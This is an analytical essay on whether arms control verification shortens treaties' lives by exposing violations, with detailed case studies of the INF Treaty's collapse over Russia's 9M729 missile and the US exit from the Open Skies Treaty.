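# Does verification shorten the life of treaties by exposing violations?

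## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. Each party takes the risk that a rival might secretly keep its weapons. Verification is how parties gather information on each other's conduct and judge whether it complies with the treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear forces in the early 1970s, they checked compliance almost entirely with satellites and other instruments outside each other's territory. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of land-based missiles and, for the first time, gave each side extensive rights to inspect sites on the other's soil. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the production and stockpiling of germ weapons, has no inspectors.

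Verification may shorten the life of treaties by exposing violations, although diplomats have long thought it helps treaties last. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, remains in force despite strong evidence of cheating. The question also matters for AI, because governments negotiating limits on the development or use of AI systems would have to decide how much checking to accept.

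The weak form of the claim is that verified treaties (those whose text provides a way to check compliance) have tended to end sooner than unverified ones. Budlong (2021) found roughly this pattern in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis on what makes arms control agreements last. The strong form adds that verified treaties end sooner because verification exposes cheating and the exposure destroys the agreement.

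The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, which had no verification provisions, and US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. If states generally include inspections in treaties with partners they distrust and leave them out where they expect no trouble, verified treaties would end sooner even if inspectors never found anything. This would be a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the two groups of treaties differed from the start.

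The strong claim therefore requires five steps: a party violates the treaty, another party or an inspectorate detects the violation, someone discloses it with evidence they are willing to state openly, another party responds, and that response ends the treaty. A case in the following sections supports the claim only if all five steps occurred. If any step is missing, the treaty either ended for another reason or did not end.

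The last three links are less automatic than they look. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) recalls a question from the American strategist Fred Iklé, "after detection, what?" The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US research organisation sceptical of arms control, answers that often nothing happens. It says the US government is usually reluctant to call out an opponent's violations because officials want to protect the arms control process. If that is right, a treaty can survive for years with poor compliance, and its survival is evidence that violations went unchallenged more than that the treaty is working.

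### How states check on one another

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used to check treaty compliance from outside the other party's territory. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, lists imaging satellites and aircraft, seismographs, radiation monitors, antennas that pick up communications, radars that track missiles, and underwater sonar. Negotiators have deliberately left the term vague. According to a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the vagueness avoids long haggling over limits and leaves room for new technology, but it can cause serious trouble once a compliance dispute begins.

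Governments built reconnaissance satellites mainly for military intelligence and would run them with or without a treaty. Satellites can detect violations of an unverified treaty as easily as those of a verified one, so a case supports the strong claim only if the treaty's own provisions helped to expose the violation. Provisions sometimes do this without on-site inspections. In the 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal forces in ways that would impede checking. A treaty with such clauses counts as verified, though only lightly.

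In a data exchange, the parties give each other lists of what they have and where they keep it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives the example of a state that declares 35,000 troops under a treaty requiring a cut of 10 per cent a year. Its next declaration should then show 31,500. The figures alone prove little, but they commit the state to a claim that others can check against satellite pictures or inspectors' findings.

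In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a place on a party's territory under rules set by the treaty. Routine inspections follow a schedule. Short-notice inspections leave less time to hide things and imply no accusation. A state that requests a challenge inspection, however, is in effect alleging a violation, and the inspected state may stall or obstruct. Some treaties also station people or equipment permanently at a factory gate. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), on long-range nuclear weapons, combined nearly all of these methods. Its inspectors could arrive at short notice, choose a deployed missile and check that it carried no more warheads than were listed in the database the parties had exchanged.

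All these methods are forms of monitoring, which means collecting facts. Deciding what the facts show is a separate step. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides verification into five stages: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysts can sort and compare the data, but leaders decide whether the other side has complied. This evaluation is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty wording may be unclear, the evidence usually has gaps, and someone has to decide how much an ambiguous activity matters.

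The US government divides the work along the same line. According to the U.S. Department of State (2024), intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts and the department leads the work on compliance. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) explains that US law requires a yearly report on the results. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), before a treaty takes effect the Senate receives a formal verification assessment signed by the Secretary of State, and will probably also get a monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies. A non-compliance finding is a formal statement by a government or an inspectorate that a party has broken a treaty. It comes at the end of the political step, which a government may decline to take.

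The Russian RS-24 missile is a good example. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. Both governments seem to have understood this, but Washington apparently chose not to pursue it. The treaty's joint commission agreed to distinguish the new type from the old by a red box fixed to the missile's container. START remained in force until it expired on schedule in December 2009. The first two of the five links arguably held, and the third did not.

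### How a treaty ends

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets the general rules for leaving or ending a treaty. A party may withdraw under the treaty's own exit clause, or all the parties may agree to end it. A treaty with a fixed term expires when that term ends. If the text has no exit clause, a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice.

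A material breach can also release states from a treaty, though how easily depends heavily on the number of parties. A breach is material if it unlawfully repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty among many states, the remaining parties can end it only by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any other innocent party may suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Exposing a violation is therefore legally far more dangerous to a two-party treaty. The heavily inspected nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had two parties or close to it, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has many, and that difference alone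 could produce some of the pattern behind the weak claim.

Suspending a treaty means ceasing to apply it without leaving it. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the 2010 successor to START. The US State Department called the step legally invalid, and Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's central limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and within a week Russian officials were promising to observe the limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). States can therefore observe only some of a treaty's terms, both while it is in force and after it expires. Durability here means how long a treaty stays in force with its main parties applying it.

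Two other kinds of ending are easy to miscount. A later treaty can replace an earlier one, as New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011. Counting that as a failure would suggest that an unverified treaty ended early, when the parties had moved to a stricter one. A member can also leave a treaty that continues without it. The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over members' territory, on 22 November 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025), but the treaty stayed in force among the other members. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty among many states does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect.

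### Why verification might lengthen a treaty's life

Most specialists would expect the opposite of the strong claim, and they have good reasons. The first is deterrence. A state that thinks others will catch it may not cheat, which leaves no violation to expose. UNIDIR points out that even an imperfect system can deter cheating, because a violator can never be sure that its activity will stay hidden or for how long. Woolf adds that concealment costs money and may leave the cheating state less confident that its hidden weapons would be militarily useful.

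Verification also lets honest parties prove that they are complying. Without it, a state that hears rumours about a rival has little evidence to check them against and may leave a treaty that nobody has broken. Inspections also provide information that a party would lose by leaving. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, warned in 2009 that when START expired the United States would lose a significant source of information on Russian nuclear forces. Many verified treaties set up a commission, like the one that led to the red-painted box, where the parties can privately settle disputes over badly worded clauses or technical lapses before they lead to public accusations.

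Verification does not deter a government that does not mind being caught. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thinks the weapons themselves were a far stronger deterrent during the Cold War than verification was. She also read the classified minutes of the main US–Soviet commission and found little cooperation and many accusations in the Reagan years, though she suspects the dialogue was still worth having. This side of the argument also has a selection effect. UNIDIR notes that strict verification may discourage the few states that never meant to comply from joining. If those states stay out, their absence will partly explain why verified treaties look better obeyed and perhaps longer-lived.

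### Survival and compliance

The two expectations concern different quantities, so they do not flatly contradict each other. A survival rate is the share of comparable treaties still in force after a given number of years. A compliance rate is the share of parties, or of years, without a violation. Budlong distinguishes the two rates, writing that longevity "does not assume full compliance".

An invented example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose there are ten verified and ten unverified treaties, each with two parties. Over twenty years, one party cheats in each of two verified treaties. Inspectors catch both, and both treaties end. One party cheats in each of eight unverified treaties, but only one is caught, and only that treaty ends. The other seventeen treaties last the full twenty years.

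| After twenty years | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 8 of 10 treaties (80%) | 9 of 10 treaties (90%) |
| True compliance rate | 18 of 20 parties (90%) | 12 of 20 parties (60%) |
| Compliance rate on the public record | 18 of 20 parties (90%) | 19 of 20 parties (95%) |
| Treaties in force and unbroken | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The unverified treaties survive better and even appear to outsiders to be better obeyed, because seven of the eight cases of cheating are never discovered. But only two of these treaties achieve their purpose. A forecaster who looked only at survival rates would choose the wrong design, while the true compliance rates alone would not show that the verified treaties are twice as likely to end.

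In this example, verification also deters cheating, yet more treaties end. It cuts the number of parties that cheat from eight to two, a quarter of the original number. But it raises the chance that a given act of cheating ends the treaty from one in eight to certainty. Because that chance rises eightfold, the number of treaties that end doubles. If verification had cut cheating to less than an eighth of its original level, the verified treaties would have lasted longer. Formal models of exposure involve the same trade-off, with parties that consider the risk when choosing whether to cheat.

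Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. To apply it to a different span of time, they can convert it into an annual risk, the chance that a treaty still in force ends within the next year. If that risk *h* is the same every year, the share of treaties surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A survival rate of 80 per cent over twenty years implies an annual risk of about 1.1 per cent, and 90 per cent implies about 0.5 per cent. Differences that small are hard to detect in a few dozen treaties, and one or two doubtful classifications, such as counting the Moscow Treaty's replacement as a death, can create or erase them.

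## The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, about seven years before American intelligence noticed the Russian missile that violated the treaty, so they did not expose the violation. The treaty looks like the clearest example of verification shortening a treaty's life because it had the most intrusive inspections of its time and ended five years after the United States publicly said that Russia had broken it.

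### The ban and the inspections

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO responded by stationing American missiles in Europe from 1983 while offering to negotiate. The resulting treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal, an exception that Russia later exploited. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

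In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Wolfgang Richter describes how inspectors verified the treaty. In July and August 1988, teams of ten made baseline visits to about 160 sites and checked their counts against lists the governments had exchanged. The lists were generally accurate. Other teams then watched crews crush, burn, blow up or cut apart the missiles.

For a short-notice visit, inspectors announced their arrival 16 hours ahead and named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed lists. Once the missiles were gone, the visits served only to confirm that the old bases and support sites stayed closed.

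Inspectors also lived outside two factories, an American team at Votkinsk in Russia and a Soviet one at Magna, Utah. They could not enter the plants but could measure and examine what came out. Votkinsk was still assembling the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose second stage differed in length from the banned SS-20's by only a few centimetres. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars carrying missile stages, because the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. The US Secretary of State complained to his Soviet counterpart, experts flew in, and the dispute ended in nine days. Inspections can evidently cause disputes even when nobody is cheating, though this one did the treaty no lasting harm.

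The treaty had unlimited duration, but its text, as published on the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* page, gave inspection rights for only 13 years, until 31 May 2001. The ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, or hiding forces from them, had no end date. After inspections ended, the treaty was only lightly verified, through national technical means. A dataset that classified the treaty by its text alone could easily miss this drop in verification.

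### The 9M729 missile

Daniel Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, described the violation in a November 2018 press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

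Detection was slow because the exception for fixed launchers depended on where a party meant to base the missile, which satellite images cannot show. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress that Washington knew of the cruise missile tests in 2008. It learned only later in the series of tests that the missile was ground-launched.

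The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to help New START through the Senate. The Congressional Research Service thinks the administration probably simply needed data from many launches before it could be confident.

In July 2014 the State Department published a formal non-compliance finding, and President Obama wrote to President Putin proposing talks. The finding did not name the missile or cite any evidence. Russia denied the accusation and complained that it had been given no details to respond to. A former State Department negotiator, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2020), recalls raising the missile with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016 without getting them to acknowledge that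 it existed.

The treaty had a body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party asked. The United States did not call a meeting until late 2016, when the commission had been idle for at least 13 years. The November session made no progress. A month later, according to press reports, Russia moved some of the missiles from the test range to an operational base, and a senior US general confirmed the deployment in March 2017.

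Late in 2017 the United States finally named the missile. Russia then admitted that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could fly to a banned range, and a second commission meeting that December failed too. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range launch in September 2017. This is a weak defence because the 9M729 is a cruise missile, and the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. The treaty used the greatest distance flown in tests for new ballistic missiles.

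President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. At talks in Geneva in January, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile if the Americans would demonstrate that their missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, since a display would not reveal its range. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin announced a matching suspension the same day, and it took formal effect on 4 March, according to the US Department of Defense. The treaty ended on 2 August.

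| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence observes early tests | 2008 | |
| US officials raise concerns with Congress | Late 2011 | About 3 years |
| They complain privately to Russia | May 2013 | About 1½ years |
| The State Department publishes its finding | July 2014 | 14 months |
| The US withdrawal takes effect | August 2019 | 5 years |

The whole sequence took about 11 years, and nearly half of that came after the public accusation.

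The evidence remains in some doubt because the United States never published it. Officials told Ryan that they were protecting intelligence sources and methods (*After the INF Treaty*, 2017). Scott Ritter, a former US intelligence officer who helped implement arms control treaties in the Soviet Union, suggests an innocent explanation in *How Politics Trump Intel in the US-Russia Nuke Treaty Pullout* (The American Conservative). Russia may have tested a new guidance system on a legal long-range naval missile and then on the shorter-range 9M729, and American analysts may have mistaken the two missiles for one.

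The public record does not rule out Ritter's account, but it has become harder to believe. The United States showed its evidence to some NATO allies. In October 2018 the alliance called a violation only the "most plausible assessment", but by December its foreign ministers had endorsed the finding outright. Podvig and Woolf criticise Washington's handling of the dispute as piecemeal and opaque, but they think its evidence was, by all indications, convincing. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, the missile's range was well over the treaty's limit.

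### Russia's counter-accusations

Russia accused the United States of three violations. Podvig and Woolf trace some of these complaints to 2000 and 2001, so Russia did not invent all of them to deflect attention from the 9M729.

One Russian complaint concerned the target missiles that the United States used to test its missile defences. A target called Hera, built with motors from retired long-range missiles, flew about 1,000 kilometres. American officials replied that the treaty explicitly allowed old booster stages for research and that the targets had never carried warheads.

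Russia also argued that armed drones were ground-launched cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, a definition that fits drones fairly well. The United States replied that a drone, like an aircraft, returns after releasing its weapons. In *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty*, the Russian specialist Alexey Arbatov (2018) accepts both points and concludes that the parties should have updated the text.

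The complaint about the Mk-41 launcher was more serious. On US warships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors, and in 2016 the United States put a land version in Romania. Washington said the land version lacked the software and fire-control equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. The Congressional Research Service finds that the treaty's wording favours the American position, because the ban covered only launchers for *ground-launched* missiles and nobody had fired such a missile from a Mk-41. But it expected Russia to be hard to convince, since the treaty did not require the land and ship versions to look different.

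Ryan thinks the United States may have come so close to violating the treaty that the difference was negligible. That seems too generous to Russia. A launcher that might fire a banned missile after modification is less serious than a banned missile that a country has tested and deployed. Russia's complaint about the launcher still mattered because it gave Moscow something to trade and a reason, or at least an excuse, not to yield.

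Inspections might have settled much of this. Arbatov proposed that Russians make short-notice visits to the base in Romania and that Americans visit Russian missile units, where they would judge the 9M729's range from the length of its launch tube or fuel section. Neither government took up the idea. On this view, the treaty suffered from too little verification.

### What exposed the cheating

The INF Treaty meets the strong claim's requirements only in part. Russia almost certainly violated the treaty, and the United States detected the violation, accused Russia, and then withdrew. But treaty inspectors had no part in the detection. American intelligence found the missile using methods that remain secret, and no public evidence suggests that it would have missed the missile without an inspection clause in the treaty.

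The treaty's rules may have helped a little to expose the violation. The ban on concealing forces from satellites remained in place, and without a legal limit of 500 kilometres nobody would have called the 9M729 a violation. But any arms treaty, verified or not, sets a legal limit. The rule on fixed launchers helped Russia, because it gave the long-range tests an innocent explanation.

The inspections produced no crisis of this kind while they were running. By the end of May 1991 the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets 230, and Richter reports that both countries finished destroying their missiles in compliance with the treaty and ahead of schedule. The years of inspections are therefore modest evidence against the strong claim. They are only modest evidence because relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good for much of that time.

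The negotiator in The Foreign Service Journal thinks the treaty was "vulnerable to violation" without inspections, and extending them past 2001 might have made Russia more cautious. But the old inspections were poorly suited to catching the 9M729, which is a cruise missile. Inspection teams visited listed sites and looked for known missiles, and the factory monitors watched for ballistic missiles. Podvig and Woolf point out that the procedures were never designed to check the characteristics of new weapons. Catching the 9M729 would probably have required new rights, such as visits to cruise missile units and test ranges.

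Nelson (2019), in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, goes further and argues the opposite of the strong claim. She argues that members are less likely to leave a treaty the more information it provides, and that the INF Treaty lost much of its value when inspections stopped. By 2019 the United States had no inspection rights left to lose by leaving. But no American official seems to have given this as a reason for leaving, and one treaty is not enough evidence that access would have changed the decision.

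The lack of agreed facts did more obvious damage. In their 1980s dispute over a Soviet radar, both governments at least knew which building was at issue. In the 9M729 dispute, the United States did not publicly describe the nature of the violation until 30 November 2018, nearly six weeks after Trump had announced the withdrawal. Much of the exposure therefore came too late to have caused that decision, though it helped to justify it.

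### Why the United States left

In October 2018, Trump gave two reasons for withdrawing from the treaty: Russia had violated it, and China had never joined, which left China free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. When the White House announced the suspension in February 2019, it emphasised Russia, saying that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed.

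The Trump administration's change of course helps separate the two reasons for leaving. In December 2017, after a year-long review, it said it still supported the treaty and planned more diplomacy, economic penalties for the companies involved, and research on an American missile that would comply with it. By then it had named the 9M729 and confirmed that Russia was deploying it. Ten months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave. Russia had fielded more of the missiles in the meantime, but the basic facts of the violation had not changed.

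John Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. In 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should either bring other countries into the treaty or abandon it. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that Bolton is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal than Russia's 9M729 missile. That may go too far, since Defense Secretary James Mattis, who had earlier hoped to bring Russia back into compliance, was also calling the situation "untenable" by October 2018. But the timing suggests that the choice of officials mattered at least as much as any new fact about the missile.

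The Obama administration had known about the tests for years and stayed in the treaty. Its officials believed that the treaty still served the United States and its allies, and they wanted Russia to return to compliance. Leaving would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. They also thought that publicity was restraining Russia. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that Russia knew its programme "has been exposed" and was not free to pursue it without constraint. The first reported deployment came a year later, in Obama's last weeks in office, so exposure may have delayed the missile but did not stop it. Trump therefore faced a somewhat worse violation than Obama had for most of his presidency, because Russia had now deployed the missile as well as tested it.

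Exposure still made withdrawal easier. After the 2014 finding, Congress used successive defence bills to respond. It told the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile of its own, and in the law for 2019 it stated that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. Podvig and Woolf add that some Obama officials saw little hope of domestic support for any new arms control while the dispute was unresolved. The finding also helped win the allies' support. In February 2019 NATO declared that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end, which it would hardly have done if Washington had left because of China alone.

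The exit clause let a party leave, without proof of a violation, if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had put its supreme interests at risk. A president worried about China could have tried that argument. The accusation against Russia seems to have contributed substantially to the withdrawal and probably brought it forward, but it was not enough alone, because the treaty survived for five years after the finding, under two presidents.

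Russia had also lost interest in the treaty well before anyone accused it of a violation. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Putin also threatened to leave that year over American missile-defence plans in Europe. Coats believed Russia cheated instead of leaving so that the United States would stay bound while Russia quietly built its own force. Schneider made much the same argument in *Arms Control* in 2014. If they are right, the treaty might have lasted longer had Washington kept quiet about the violations, but it would have limited only the United States.

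### Missiles deployed since 2019

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. The test used a Mk-41 launcher, the type Russia had complained about, although the Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. In April 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the northern Philippines for an exercise and left it there afterwards. It brought Typhon to Japan for another exercise in September 2025.

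Russia had declared a moratorium, promising not to deploy intermediate-range missiles first, but this meant little to governments that believed it had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. The INF Treaty had ended six years earlier, although some reference works list the 2025 date as Russia's withdrawal from it. Russia stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus in December 2025 and fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026.

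The location of the American launchers is evidence about why Washington left. In June 2019 NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, and that August South Korea's defence ministry said it had no plans to consider hosting American intermediate-range missiles (Arms Control Association, 2019). When the US Army sent a launcher abroad and left it there, it chose the Philippines, which is within Tomahawk range of China and far from the Russian missiles that Washington had formally cited as its reason for withdrawing.

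## The Open Skies Treaty

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, fifteen months after the INF Treaty ended. It again cited Russian violations, this time restrictions on the unarmed observation flights that members make over one another's territory. Unlike the INF inspections, these flights themselves exposed Russia's breaches, so this case is a better test of the strong claim.

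### How the flights worked

President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, before reconnaissance satellites existed. The Soviet Union refused because it regarded them as espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The resulting treaty was signed in March 1992, took effect on 1 January 2002, and had 34 members by 2020.

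Each year, every member has an active quota, the number of flights it may make, and a passive quota, the number it must accept. Members negotiate both every autumn, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission. The United States had a quota of 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, while no other member had more than 12, as Davis writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

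A visiting team gives 72 hours' notice of a flight and submits its route after it arrives. The host has four hours to propose changes, and the two sides have eight hours in all to agree. The team must finish within 96 hours of its arrival unless both sides agree otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. The host can ask for a different route, height or time because of weather or safety, but it cannot put any place off limits. Its officials fly on the aircraft with the visitors.

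*The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019) lists the permitted sensors as still and video cameras that resolve details as small as 30 centimetres, infrared scanners that resolve 50 centimetres, and radar that resolves 3 metres. Members may use only equipment that every member could buy, and any member can veto a new sensor. The observing and observed countries both receive the images, and other members can buy copies. Small countries without satellites gained most from this. American officials told the Senate in 1992 that the United States would learn little new.

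By late 2019 the members had made about 1,500 flights. Graef (2020) reports in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* that almost a third of them went over Russia and Belarus. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

The Open Skies Treaty required its members to accept observation flights and limited no weapons. Refusing a flight was therefore itself a breach, whereas INF inspectors checked whether each side was keeping a separate promise about missiles. This makes the treaty hard to score on any scale of verification. It also rules out comparing it with an unverified version, since there would have been no treaty without the flights.

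### Russia's restrictions

After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border, and from May 2010 Russia applied that rule to its borders with the two regions. In its 2020 compliance report, the U.S. State Department answered that all the other members consider the regions part of Georgia, which is itself a member.

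Georgia responded in 2012 by closing its airspace to Russian observation flights. In April 2018 Russia offered to reopen the corridor if Georgia would accept Russian flights again, but a year later it rejected a joint American, Swedish and German plan to fly there. This dispute did more practical damage than any other. Members set flight quotas by consensus, and the dispute kept them from agreeing on any for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year. The treaty survived, and flights resumed in 2019.

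The second dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Flights from Kubinka airfield could cover up to 5,500 kilometres, but in 2014 Russia limited the distance flown over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. It blamed a Polish flight that had allegedly endangered civil aviation. The treaty's commission had already barred members from shortening an airfield's maximum distance, so the limit was a fairly clear breach. It mattered less militarily because, as Woolf points out, crews could still fly over Kaliningrad and observe activity there.

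In February 2020 Russia allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team to fly 505 kilometres over the territory. Davis suggests that Russia may have timed the flight to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty. The United States later reported that Russia's standing policy had not changed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

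The most serious refusal came in September 2019, when an American and Canadian team planned to fly over a large Russian military exercise near Orenburg. In the State Department's account, the team arrived on 16 September, and the Russians signed its flight plan the next day after two minor changes. On 19 September, after the first leg, Russian officials said that air traffic control would not permit the second. Several hours later they produced an airspace notice dated 16 September that restricted flights within 150 kilometres of Orenburg airfield.

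The team proposed spending less time over the exercise, and Russia refused. The team then also offered to fly at 37,000 feet, although the notice restricted only flights below 27,000 feet. Russia refused again, even though an airliner could have legally flown the same path. Russia instead offered a slot after the exercise, and the team went home. Russia's safety argument is hard to believe given the height the team had offered, and a large exercise is the sort of activity the treaty was meant to let other countries observe.

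Russia also had complaints. In September 2017 the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres, stopped waiving certain American air safety rules for Russian flights, and withdrew overnight accommodation at some airfields. American officials called these steps legal and reversible, and meant them to push Russia back into compliance. Russia retaliated within weeks by ending overnight stays at three of its own airfields and dropping several arrangements that had made flights easier. In 2018 the United States also blocked approval of new Russian digital cameras, though they met the treaty's resolution limits, and reversed the decision late that year. The American measures did not bring Russia back into compliance.

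### Quick exposure and slow accusations

A crew knows when its requested flight has been refused, whereas a government can hide a missile for years. When Russia rejected a route, the visiting team usually changed its plan under protest, and the Americans recorded the reason in their mission reports. The United States had no secret sources to protect, so it could publish a day-by-day account of the Orenburg refusal, but it never published its evidence on the 9M729 missile. The two sides mostly agreed on what had happened and argued about what the treaty allowed.

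According to Davis, the public versions of the American compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 expressed serious concerns but did not formally find Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration had drafted in full, formally found Russia in violation.

| Restriction | Start | Formal US finding of a violation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor by Abkhazia and South Ossetia | 2010 | 2018 | About 8 years |
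| Kaliningrad limit | 2014 | 2018 | About 4 years |
| Refused flight near Orenburg | 2019 | 2020 | Under a year |

The first two restrictions were publicly known during this time. The Congressional Research Service (2016) described the corridor and the limits on flights over Moscow and Chechnya, and noted that American complaints in the commission had resolved nothing. By 2018, Russia's conduct on the corridor had hardly changed in eight years, but the United States had a new administration.

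Open Skies also shows how verification can create violations as well as reveal them, because every rule about access is another rule that a party can break. A closely verified treaty may therefore have a longer record of breaches than an unverified one, even if its members keep to every limit on weapons.

### Why the United States left

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020, and it took effect on 22 November after the required six months' notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, he cited the corridor, the Kaliningrad limit and the Orenburg refusal, and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance.

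Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*, William Evanina, a senior American counterintelligence official, welcomed the exit because Russia had for years used the flights to study civilian infrastructure. The State Department did not list this use of the flights among Russia's violations, and the complaint would have remained even if Russia had opened all its airspace.

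European governments accepted much of the case against Russia but disagreed with the American decision to withdraw. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russian restrictions for undermining the treaty. Yet ten NATO members and two partner countries said in a joint statement that they regretted the American decision, shared the concerns about Russia, and would keep applying the treaty. Critics of the withdrawal argued that the breaches did not defeat the treaty's purpose and that diplomacy could resolve them, according to the Arms Control Association.

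The allies' decision to stay is the best evidence against the strong claim that exposing violations is enough by itself to make a government leave. They had seen the same breaches, and some had flown the rejected routes themselves, but no member other than the United States left because of them. But the United States had less to lose by leaving than most of its allies, because it had its own satellites.

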